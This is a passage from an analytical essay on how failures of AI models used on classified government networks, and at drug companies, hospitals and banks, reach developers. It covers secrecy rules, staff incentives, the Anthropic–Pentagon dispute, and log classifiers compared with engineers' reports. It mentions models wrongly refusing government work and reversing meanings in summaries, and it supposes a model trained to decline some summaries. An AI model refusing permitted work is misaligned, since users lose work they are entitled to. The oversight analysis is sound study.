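The restriction on lawyers may help explain why no wrong answers from Claude Gov appeared in Anthropic's lawsuit. Even if a cleared Anthropic engineer had known of any, the company could not have given the details to its outside trial lawyers without the department's permission.

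### What she must report, and to whom

The manual's long list of mandatory reports includes espionage, suspicious contacts, lost documents and doubts about an employee's character, but not wrong answers from software. The closest item requires cleared defence contractors to report cyber incidents on classified systems that they operate or that others operate for them. An AI agent that deleted files might count, because eCFR defines a cyber incident broadly enough to include actions over a network that damage information, but a summary that wrongly left out the word "not" would not. Any such report goes to the government, and the developer learns of it only if it operates the system.

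The rules are much stricter if she says too much. If she pastes the truck message into her company's ordinary chat system, her employer must immediately begin an inquiry. If the inquiry confirms that classified information has leaked, the employer reports to the government's security authority and, if it works on a government site, to the head of that site. The final report includes her name, her social security number, any earlier violations and the disciplinary action taken against her. The employer must also track such violations to spot a pattern of carelessness.

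### The contract's own secrecy terms

To find out whether her particular bare statement is secret, an engineer needs the contract's security specification, usually DD Form 254, and the classification guides that come with it, because the general rules do not settle the question. Agencies must include such a specification in every classified contract, under eCFR's *§ 2004.30 Security classification requirements and guidance*. According to the U.S. Army's *FAR CLAUSE* guidance, the form specifies what level of information a contractor's staff will see, what clearances they need and how they must store, send and destroy the information.

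The government makes the final decision on this guidance, but contractors may advise on it. A developer could therefore ask for a line in the guide such as "A statement that the model omits, invents or reverses words is unclassified if it does not identify the language, subject, office or date." The engineer could then send many such statements without having to argue for each one. This would be among the easiest improvements to make. The public doesn't know whether any AI developer has obtained such a line, since the government has withheld the relevant parts of OpenAI's contract.

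Defence contracts may also include a clause on unclassified information. *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), part of the defence department's purchasing rules, forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about the contract to "anyone outside the Contractor's organization" without the contracting officer's written approval. It exempts information that is already public and work that the contracting officer has approved as fundamental research. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose.

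This clause does not stop an OpenAI engineer from giving the bare statement to OpenAI's own training staff, because they belong to the same organisation, but it could stop a partner's engineer from giving it to the developer. If a Palantir engineer had noticed a missing "not" in Claude Gov's summaries and the contract contained this clause, Palantir would have needed approval to pass even an unclassified statement to Anthropic, a separate company, unless the department had already approved such exchanges. A subcontractor must send its release requests through the prime contractor, which adds another office to the chain.

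An unclassified report may still be controlled unclassified information (CUI). ISOO says CUI guidance from before 2026 remains in effect. People do not need a clearance to receive CUI, but sharing it must serve a lawful government purpose and respect any limits the agency has marked on it. One marking excludes foreign nationals, and another limits the information to federal employees and contractors.

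If the bare statement is controlled unclassified information (CUI), the training staff can probably receive it, since the government benefits from a model that does not reverse the meaning of messages. But the developer has to keep it on systems that meet federal security standards, and its usual bug tracker may not meet them. Misusing CUI normally leads to contractual or disciplinary penalties rather than prison.

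The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, limits what vendors may do with data from civilian agencies. It directs agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from training commercial or public models on an agency's non-public prompts and outputs without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it would not apply to the Top Secret network.

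If the same fault appeared at the CDC, for example, the agency might let the engineer show the full exchange to the training staff to diagnose the problem. The staff could not add it to the training data unless the CDC explicitly agreed. The memorandum restricts training, so it is less clear whether they could keep the exchange as a test for future models. The invented passage does not raise this question because it contains no agency data.

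For the Top Secret network, the rules together give roughly these results:

| What she passes on | Cleared colleague who needs it for the contract | Uncleared training staff | The public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full exchange | Yes, in an approved place | No | No |
| Detailed description | Yes, in an approved place | No, unless the agency decides that the language and subject are not secret | No |
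| Bare statement | Yes | Yes, if the agency's guidance or a reviewer treats it as unclassified | Only with separate approval |
| Invented passage | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Only with separate approval |

The eCFR requires separate review and approval before public release of information about a classified contract, even if the information is unclassified. A developer would need this approval to include the bare statement in the published safety report for its next model.

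### How a sanitised report gets out

A sanitised report is an account of a failure that leaves out the classified or confidential details and that an authorised reviewer has released. Agencies differ in how they handle such reports, but the engineer's would probably go through these steps:

1. She writes the bare statement and the invented passage on the classified network and puts the full exchange in a classified addendum. The contractor rules recommend an addendum when only a small part of a document is secret.
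2. She checks the unclassified part against the contract's security specification and the agency's classification guide. If neither covers model faults, she asks the government office that runs the contract.
3. A government reviewer reads it, considers what it would reveal alongside earlier reports, and checks the file for hidden data.
4. Someone with authority to transfer files moves the approved text to an unclassified network.
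5. If the text must go to another company, the contracting officer may have to approve that as well.
6. The training staff run the invented passage and try to reproduce the fault.

The disclosure clause requires at least ten days' notice but sets no deadline for the contracting officer to answer. Form 4414 sets a limit of 30 working days for SCI, but a reviewer can still refuse on the last day.

The invented passage is worth the most effort, because the training staff can run it repeatedly to see whether a repair works. It is also easy to get wrong, because the engineer does not know what causes the fault. She chose bakery letters because they were harmless, but perhaps the model drops "not" only with a certain Farsi verb form, or only when a message contains many place names. If her passage lacks the feature that triggers the fault, the model will handle the passage correctly and the training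 staff may conclude that the fault is gone.

The engineer should therefore test the passage on the classified network before asking for its release. She might write twenty passages, each with a different feature of the original messages, and find that three of them trigger the mistake. The training staff would learn more from those three than from the bare statement, but an outsider might too. If all three contain military ranks and road numbers, the reviewer may reasonably object.

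A passage that fails reliably on the classified network may still work well at headquarters, because the agency's system may give the model secret instructions or cut long documents into pieces before the model reads them. The training staff would want to know how long the pieces were and what the instructions contained, and each answer might need another review. If she needed seven rounds, as the engineer with the drifting laser machine did, reviews of 30 working days each would take 42 weeks.

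### Why the fault may stop with a cleared researcher

Suppose a cleared researcher from the developer visits the agency and reads the full exchange. He recognises at once that the model learned to cut small words because the people who graded summaries during training preferred short ones. He knows which team could fix the problem, but nobody on that team has a clearance.

If the agency accepts that the bare statement is unclassified, the engineer can ask the team to test negation in long translated texts. He cannot explain why the request is urgent or mention that an analyst nearly passed on the wrong date. The team may have 400 other suspected faults, many reported with full examples from paying customers, and could reasonably leave his until later.

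If the agency has decided that the fault is a secret vulnerability, the engineer cannot make the request. If he suggested a negation test without giving a reason, his colleagues could easily guess it, because they know where he has been for the past week. The developer therefore cannot use the failure report, even though the engineer has read and understood it.

The developer could instead let cleared staff adjust a copy of the model inside the classified network. That might fix the problem for this agency if it has enough computing power and the developer agrees to bring the model and its training tools there. But a model trained on secret messages could reproduce parts of them, so the agency would be unlikely to release the repaired version. The commercial model and the copies at other agencies would still have the fault.

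A better safeguard is for the developer to look for such faults itself before anyone reports them. It needs no permission to translate public newspaper articles, ask the model to summarise them and count the missing negations. Under the rules in the eCFR, the results would not become classified just because an agency had secretly found the same thing, if the developer used no classified information to get them. But this works only for faults the developer can imagine, and most of the faults in the factories von Hippel and Tyre studied had surprised the designers.

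### Going to an inspector general or Congress

If the agency knows that the summaries are sometimes wrong and orders analysts to keep using them for air strikes, the engineer may want to report this to a higher authority. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors and subcontractors from reprisal when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement of a contract, violations of law connected with it, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The engineer can make such a report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office or the officials who manage the contract.

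Work for intelligence agencies falls under separate laws. A contractor's employee on this work can take an "urgent concern" about a serious problem to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If so, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

A dropped "not" would rarely qualify by itself, because it is an ordinary defect. The engineer would also need evidence that someone had handled it with gross negligence or ignored a specific danger. The NISPOM's hotlines are even less suitable, because they exist for security problems such as a safe left open.

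These channels also direct reports away from the developer. An inspector general investigates the agency or the contract and has no general duty to tell the vendor's training staff what went wrong with the model. A congressional committee might hold a closed hearing and write a classified report. For defence contracts, the law protects an engineer from reprisal for reporting to an official at her own company who handles misconduct, but it does not give that official a clearance. The engineer could tell an uncleared compliance officer that she had a serious concern, but not what the messages contained.

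Congress may soon find it harder to learn about faults from the companies. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argues that contractors must now choose between risking their business today and facing contempt proceedings later.

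If a committee asked OpenAI how often its model reversed the meaning of messages, OpenAI would have to consult the administration before answering. The order places that duty on companies, not on an engineer who approaches Congress on her own. She would still have to make sure that the person she told was authorised to hear classified details.

### The same fault at a private customer

Private customers also keep secrets, but most of them can authorise disclosure themselves. Suppose a drug company uses the model to summarise laboratory reports, and the model changes "the compound did not dissolve" to "the compound dissolved". The engineer has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the compound's name may be a trade secret. If a manager at the drug company agrees, the engineer can send the whole report to the developer's training staff that afternoon, including colleagues who are foreign nationals.

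Without permission, an engineer must rely on the contract. Many business contracts let a vendor use customer data to provide support but not to train models. Under such a contract, she could show the exchange to a specialist working on the customer's problem, but the training staff would have to write their own examples. A careless disclosure could lead to a lawsuit for damages. Stealing trade secrets is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which an honest fault report would not show.

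Nondisclosure agreements vary far more than the government's rules. A strict one may cover everything the engineer learns on the customer's premises, including the bare fact that the product failed, while a loose one may let the vendor keep and use general knowledge about how its product performs. Developers can improve their access to failure reports by asking for a loose agreement, and a large developer with many eager customers will often get one.

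Hospitals have less freedom, because the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients as well as the hospital. An AI vendor that handles patient records for a hospital may use and disclose them only as the law and its contract with the hospital allow. If the model changes "should not receive penicillin" to "should receive penicillin", the hospital has good reason to want the model fixed, but it cannot send the patient's file to anyone it likes.

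HIPAA specifies how to sanitise a report. The hospital, or the vendor if its contract permits, can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, exact dates and record numbers. The privacy rule then no longer applies, provided it has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. A qualified expert can instead certify that the risk of identification is very small. The engineer can remove the identifiers in an hour and keep the sentence about penicillin. Secrecy law has no equivalent list for a Top Secret message, where the sentence about the trucks may itself be the secret. Knowingly disclosing patient records in violation of HIPAA can bring up to a year in prison, or up to ten if done for commercial advantage.

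Bank supervision is the closest private parallel to classified work. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other regulators write confidential letters about a bank's weaknesses, which belong to the regulator even when they are in the bank's files. Suppose a bank's AI model summarises "the bank has not corrected its controls" as "the bank has corrected its controls". The bank may want to show the developer the whole letter, but it cannot waive the regulator's rights.

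Under Federal Reserve rules from 2020, a bank may share such material with a technology vendor that needs it to provide its services and has agreed in writing to protect it. The vendor may not use it for any other purpose. The engineer can therefore investigate the fault for the bank, but she cannot add the letter to a collection of tests for the next model without the regulator's approval. Unauthorised disclosure could lead to prosecution for misusing government property. She could still report the bare statement if it revealed nothing about the examination and the bank's contract allowed it.

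| Where the fault occurred | Who can release the full exchange | How the training staff could get a useful version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top Secret network | The agency that classified it | A government reviewer releases a bare statement or an invented passage |
| Drug company | The company | The company agrees, or the contract already allows it |
| Hospital | The hospital, within privacy law | Someone removes the 18 identifiers, or an expert certifies the record |
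| Bank, with an examiner's letter | The regulator | The engineer describes the fault without revealing anything about the examination |

The private cases show that secrecy alone doesn't have to prevent detailed failure reports. The drug company may guard its compound as closely as the agency guards its messages, but one manager can weigh the risk and decide whether to share the details. On a classified network, the analyst who wants the repair usually has no authority to release the evidence needed to make it.

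### How the United Kingdom differs

A British engineer would face a similar problem under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers government contractors as well as officials. The maximum prison sentence for unlawful disclosure is two years, much less than in the United States. For most contractors, prosecutors must also show that a disclosure about defence or intelligence was damaging. They would find this difficult with a bare statement about dropped negations, unless they could show that an enemy might exploit the fault. They don't have to show damage if a minister has formally notified the person because of close work with the intelligence agencies. A notified person can commit an offence by disclosing any information about security or intelligence that came from the job.

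The Act also treats a contractor's disclosure as lawful if it serves the purposes of the contracted work and breaks no official restriction. If the Ministry of Defence made fault reporting part of the engineer's work, she would have a better legal basis for telling the developer. The ministry can still restrict who hears the details. It sets out what is secret in a "security aspects letter", which serves much the same purpose as DD Form 254. A developer that wanted the bare statement treated as unclassified would try to have that written into the letter.

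British law protects her less if she wants to expose a danger the ministry has ignored. The Act has no public-interest defence, and employment law does not protect a whistleblower whose disclosure is a crime.

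## Whether embedded staff have reason to report failures

Permission to report a failure does not give the engineer a reason to report it. Suppose the agency lets her tell her company that its model drops "not" from about 3% of long summaries. She still has to write the report, test her invented passages and answer the reviewer's questions. That could easily take a week of her time, spread over two months, for a fault that most of the analysts have never noticed.

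### What the engineer gains and loses

AI developers have said little publicly about how they assess individual forward-deployed engineers. But companies hire these engineers to get systems into use, so they probably judge them by adoption and prompt delivery. The customer's criteria are similar, since Hegseth's strategy ties funding largely to usage and mission impact. An engineer whose summarization tool goes from 400 daily users in March to 900 in June looks successful even if some of the summaries are wrong.

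An embedded engineer who is judged on usage has a strong reason to report some faults and a weak one to report others. If the model refuses to summarise a document, the analyst gives up on the tool, usage falls, and the engineer wants a repair by next week. If a summary leaves out a "not" and no analyst notices, she loses no users. If she reports the error, the office may suspend the tool while someone investigates, and usage would fall to zero. Even an engineer who never hides anything would probably spend more effort on refusals than on wrong answers.

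She also has reasons to report the missing "not". Most engineers dislike leaving something broken, and she would look worse if a commander found the fault first. A clear example of a fault nobody knew about could also impress the researchers at headquarters. OpenAI's posting for government engineers lists field feedback among their duties, so a manager there could count a confirmed fault in an engineer's favour, though it is unclear how much that would offset a missed delivery date.

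The engineer's loyalty to the people she works with may matter more than either. The analyst who showed her the message about the trucks did her a favour. A government reviewer will read the report before her company does, and may ask why the analyst's office passed on summaries without checking them. If the analyst gets into trouble, her colleagues will stop showing the engineer their mistakes. So the engineer might not tell headquarters about the failure, partly to protect her best source of information, which is a more respectable motive than protecting her usage figures.

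The best evidence on how such pressures affect reporting comes from auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

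The auditors had a stronger reason to keep quiet than a forward-deployed engineer does. The factory paid them directly and could face penalties if the auditors told the truth, whereas the agency pays the engineer's employer and usually wants the fault fixed. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer could strengthen the engineer's reason to report fairly cheaply, by occasionally sending a second cleared person to recheck 200 summaries and letting the engineer expect it.

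Another remedy is to rotate staff before they grow too close to their hosts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how many years each can stay at the same plant, to keep them objective. Rotation has a drawback for an AI developer, because the engineer who has been at a site longest probably has the most friends to protect but also knows the most about the model's failures. In the factories that von Hippel and Tyre studied, some faults appeared only after users had changed how they worked, and a newly arrived engineer would be slow to notice such faults.

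### What the vendor gains and loses

The people who train a developer's next model should want to hear about the missing "not". If the commercial version has the same fault, it could reverse the meaning of a drug company's laboratory report, and they would much rather learn of the fault from an engineer than from a customer's complaint.

The developer's government sales staff may not welcome failure reports. When the customer is an ordinary company, an embedded engineer can tell headquarters about a fault without the customer knowing. On a classified network she usually can't, because a government reviewer has to approve what leaves. Suppose the developer has a $100 million renewal pending, and its sales staff think a written admission of the fault would cut their chance of winning it from 80% to 75%. By that estimate, the admission would cost them $5 million on average. The report's benefits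 go to other teams and customers, so it can be good for the company and still unwelcome to the engineer's own manager.

A separate deployment business, such as the one OpenAI launched in May, makes this worse. Its revenue comes from deployments, so its managers have less to gain from a better model two years from now. A developer can offset this by having cleared engineers report to the research side, or by letting someone there decide their bonuses.

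A vendor may also worry that the customer will take a question or an admission as a sign of disloyalty. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War gave vendors some reason for this worry.

### The question about the Maduro raid

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. In February, two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. A senior administration official said in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid. The official said the question "caused real concerns across the Department of War" because it suggested that the company might not approve.

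Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* later gave a fuller version. A senior official said that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask about the raid. The official said the Anthropic executive had asked in a way that implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot".

Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, gave a slightly different account. In it, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins, rather than in a special call, and the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved. A senior defence official said the executive was alarmed and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary, later said publicly that Palantir had notified the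 department.

Anthropic denied it. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the department, and had not done so with partners, including Palantir, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The company told Albergotti that the account of the exchange was "false" and that it had not expressed concerns to any partner.

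These accounts conflict on whether Anthropic expressed disapproval, but they may describe the same conversation. The denial doesn't rule out routine technical talk, which would happen at a regular check-in. An Anthropic official might have asked, "Was Claude used in that, and did it hold up?" A Palantir executive who knew that Anthropic was arguing with the department over usage limits might have taken this as a complaint. Anthropic later suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account of the appeal. But nobody has published a transcript or named the two people, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right.

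The Pentagon received Palantir's impression of Anthropic's attitude, and Palantir had interests of its own. It was the main channel through which the department used Claude, and Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, quotes its chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying "It's our stack that runs the LLMs". If Claude had stopped working in the middle of an operation, Palantir's product would have failed too. Karp also thinks the department should have "wide license" to use such models against foreign adversaries, so he disagreed with Anthropic on the underlying dispute. None of this shows that the Palantir executive misreported anything, and a contractor who honestly feared a shutdown would have been right to warn its customer.

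Failure reports from Claude Gov might have had to reach Anthropic through Palantir. Palantir would then have had to decide whether to tell Anthropic that a summary was wrong, knowing that the fault might lie in its own software. Albergotti says that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a customised Palantir application, so the two companies could often have disagreed about whose fault it was.

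### How the question became part of a supply chain risk

Michael's memorandum of 2 March set out the case for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes its main conclusion, which describes the risk as growing in steps. In Michael's account, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an approval role in operations, and used the negotiations for publicity while becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. He wrote that this hostility was "even further compounded" when Anthropic's leaders "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during active operations.

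So the question was one of several reasons, and Michael presented it as making an existing problem worse. The dispute over usage terms had started the previous autumn, before the raid. The court also found nothing in the record about Anthropic being untrustworthy until the negotiations had become public, which is awkward for the claim that a conversation in January caused the rupture. (Officials may of course have been angry without writing it down.)

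Michael explained in a later declaration that he meant a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. It is undisputed that before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in that operation.

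The evidence does not show whether the executive was objecting to the raid or asking whether Claude could cope with the work. If the executive was asking about Claude, the department counted a question about possible failure as evidence of hostility. If the executive was objecting to the raid, the episode is much less relevant to failure reporting.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results.

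| | Older procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
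| On free speech | Punishment for Anthropic's public criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term, not for speech |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A retaliation claim requires a company to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found all three proved. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael repeatedly complained about its public statements in his memorandum. Lin also found that the designation broke the procurement law and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand.

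The department replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law much more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions, so the lack of a remote off switch did not decide the case. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also saw no link between the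 exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

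The majority's reading could affect how developers make repairs. Suppose a developer hears that its model drops "not" from messages about troop movements, and trains the next version to decline such summaries until it has a fix. That would be a sensible precaution, but an official could say the vendor was denying the military a function, and under this reading the vendor's good intentions would not help much. No official has made that argument about a repair, and a developer could avoid the problem by asking the agency first.

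Both cases could continue for years. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands for now. In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

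Neither ruling makes it safe to ask a question like the one about the raid. Lin's decision protects Anthropic mainly because the company spoke publicly about its usage limits, a matter of public concern. She did not decide whether the same protection covers a private question to a partner about one operation, and the engineer with the missing "not" does not plan to speak publicly.

### Whether this discourages failure reports

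Officials reacted to a question about use as if it were a threat, but it is hard to diagnose a fault without asking such questions. To learn why the model drops "not" from its summaries, an engineer has to ask what the analysts were working on, which messages they gave it and what they did with the summaries. A vendor that had followed the dispute might tell its staff to ask as little as possible.

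But the comparison is loose. An executive was asking from outside, through another company, about a famous raid in which people had died, while the two sides were in a contract dispute. A cleared engineer who asks the analyst at the next desk what went wrong is doing her job. More such engineers might even prevent misunderstandings like this, because an agency used to technical questions is less likely to take them as objections.

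The government's use of the CDC refusals is more worrying because they were an actual failure, which Anthropic had helped to fix. The department listed them with the raid question among its reasons for losing trust in the company. A vendor's lawyer could conclude that even if the vendor admits and repairs a fault, the government may cite it in a brief the following year. Lin gave the argument little weight, but a vendor would rather not depend on a judge to reject it.

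There is some evidence that the dispute has made people more cautious. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without warning. Both groups supported Anthropic's case and worried mostly about public debate and contracts. Neither described an engineer who had found a fault and decided not to report it.

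I would guess the dispute makes vendors somewhat slower to put awkward questions in writing, especially about operations that have gone badly. One disputed conversation cannot show that they report fewer failures, and Anthropic kept talking to several agencies about its newer model, Mythos, afterwards, which suggests otherwise. A better test would compare how many faults the same engineers reported before and after February 2026, but only the companies and agencies could do that.

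### Inside the developer

When the report about the missing "not" reaches the developer's headquarters, the person who receives it can fix the problem or put it in a queue if it is a plain defect. The report is harder to handle if it means delaying a release, telling other customers or warning an outside evaluator. Somebody inside the company may then have to argue with people who would rather not hear it, and the engineer is more likely to send the next report if she thinks such arguments are safe.

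Companies can set up channels for such reports. According to Mathews, Palantir's privacy and civil liberties team helped create an ethics hotline, among other routes for employees to object to work they think crosses a line. A hotline suits an engineer who suspects illegal surveillance better than one who has found six faulty summaries. Xerox's technicians also showed that people stop using a channel if they believe nobody is listening.

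OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers bears on whether staff feel free to raise problems. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

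The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled hearing that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

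Outsiders cannot judge who is right about the policies, and the researchers have an obvious interest in describing their dismissal as a warning to others. They also worked on safety research rather than in the field, and the dispute was about information leaving the company. Telling one's own manager about a fault is much more ordinary, and OpenAI may well welcome it when an engineer does so.

She might still conclude that she should be careful about what she reports. Nearly everything she knows about the model's failures is sensitive, and she already has to satisfy the agency's rules before her employer's. If she believes OpenAI, she has learned that mishandling sensitive information can get her fired, and raising safety problems can too if she believes the researchers. Either way, it would be natural for her to ask a lawyer before sending anything, and to leave out a detail the training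 staff needed.

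## Whether engineers' reports can replace logs

An engineer who is free to report failures, and eager to, can still report only the ones she comes across and recognises. A simple formula gives the average number of reports that will reach the developer in a month:

reports = uses × failure rate × share observed × chance of noticing × chance of relaying

Uses are the prompts people send to the model. The share observed is the fraction of failures that occur in exchanges an engineer reads or a user shows her. The chance of relaying accounts for anything that can stop a report after she notices the failure, such as her own reluctance, a reviewer's refusal or a partner company that never forwards it.

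### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency sends a model 2,000,000 prompts a month, and one answer in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, so there are 200 failures a month. Engineers see 0.5% of the exchanges, so on average they see one failure a month. They notice half of the failures they see, and 40% of those they notice reach the developer in a usable form. The developer therefore receives an average of 0.2 usable reports a month, or one every five months.

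If failures occur independently and lead to an average of 0.2 reports a month, the chance of a month with no reports is e^−0.2, or 82%. If the developer installs a new version that fails twice as often, the average rises to 0.4 reports a month. The chance of a month with no reports is still 67%, so the developer will most likely receive none in a given month with either version.

Waiting for more reports helps only slowly. Over a year, the developer should expect 2.4 reports at the old failure rate and 4.8 at the new one. If it receives three, it can hardly tell which rate applies, because the old rate would produce exactly three reports in 21% of years and the new one in 15%. By the end of the year, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

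A classifier that reads all the logs does far better on the same failures. If it catches 70% of them, it finds 140. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good answers, it raises about 2,000 false alarms. Reviewing all 2,140 flags at five minutes each takes about 178 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. Only about one flag in 15 is a real failure, but if the failure rate doubled, the reviewers would confirm about 280 failures instead of 140 and would notice the change within a week or two.

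That comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because the 140 failures it flags are still on the agency's network. If the agency released 40% of them, the same share as for the engineers' reports, the developer would learn of 56, which is still 280 times as many as the engineers send.

Other assumptions give very different results:

| Change to the example | Engineers' reports a month | Chance of a silent month | Failures the classifier finds |
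| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.2 | 82% | 140 |
| Users bring problems to the engineers, who see 5% of failures | 2 | 14% | 140 |
| The mistakes read well: engineers notice 10% and the classifier catches 20% | 0.04 | 96% | 40 |
| The failures are refusals: users bring in 30%, engineers notice all of these and relay 80% | 48 | Almost zero | 190, if it catches 95% |
| Only one answer in a million fails | 0.002 | 99.8% | 1.4 |
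| Nobody anticipated this kind of fault, so the classifier cannot detect it | 0.2 | 82% | 0 |

Engineers' reports could nearly replace logs for detecting wrongful refusals, because users complain about these refusals. This fits the public record, in which the failures that reached Anthropic from government customers were refusals. Both sources are poor at revealing mistakes in plausible-sounding answers, but engineers' reports are much worse than logs.

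The false-alarm rate matters as much as the share of failures the classifier catches. At 0.01%, reviewers need 28 hours a month. At 1%, they need nearly 1,700 hours, the work of about ten full-time people. An agency would probably check only a fraction of that many flags.

The example also assumes that failures are spread evenly, which makes the engineers more likely to report at least one. Suppose the agency has 200 offices of equal size, the engineers read everything in one of them, and all 200 failures come from a single office. If that is the engineers' office, they see 200 failures, notice 100 and relay 40. Otherwise they see none. The average is still 0.2 reports a month, but the chance that they report nothing is now 99.5%, and it will be no lower next month unless the engineers move to another office.

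One good report of a fault, with a passage that reproduces it, may be enough for a developer's training staff to repair it. But the staff also have to choose which of many suspected faults to repair first, and they can't tell from a single report how often a fault occurs.

### A failure that logs miss

Suppose a maintenance office at an air base asks the model to rate the urgency of repair reports from 1 to 5. Nobody specifies which end of the scale is urgent, and the model uses 1 for the most urgent reports. The office has always used 5 for urgent work, so the screen on its wall lists the 5s first.

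An engineer on site can notice a failure that a log review can miss. Suppose a model assigns priorities to helicopter repairs on the assumption that 1 is the most urgent, but the office's software lists 5 first. In the log, a cracked rotor blade has priority 1 and a torn seat cover has priority 5. A classifier would have no reason to flag either entry, and a reviewer who shared the model's assumption would approve both. An engineer in the office would see the seat cover at the top of the screen and the rotor blade at the bottom, and would ask why.

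The engineer can find this fault without reading any prompts. It affects every item on the screen, so one visit is enough, whereas a search of two million exchanges would have found nothing. The log becomes useful once she has found the fault, because it lists every report the model has ranked for the office. The office can go back through those reports to find the aircraft that should not be flying.

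### Incident reports in hospitals

Hospitals have had both kinds of information for decades. Staff file incident reports when something goes wrong, and patients' records show much of what happened whether or not anyone files a report. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the two for 795 randomly chosen adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004.

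The researchers reviewed records using the Global Trigger Tool. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look through each record for clues such as an abnormal laboratory result, an antidote or an order to stop a drug. They investigate each clue to see whether care harmed the patient, and a doctor checks their conclusions. The researchers also ran an automated search of discharge codes, the standard labels hospitals use to summarise a stay.

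| Method | Harmful events found, out of 393 |
| --- | --- |
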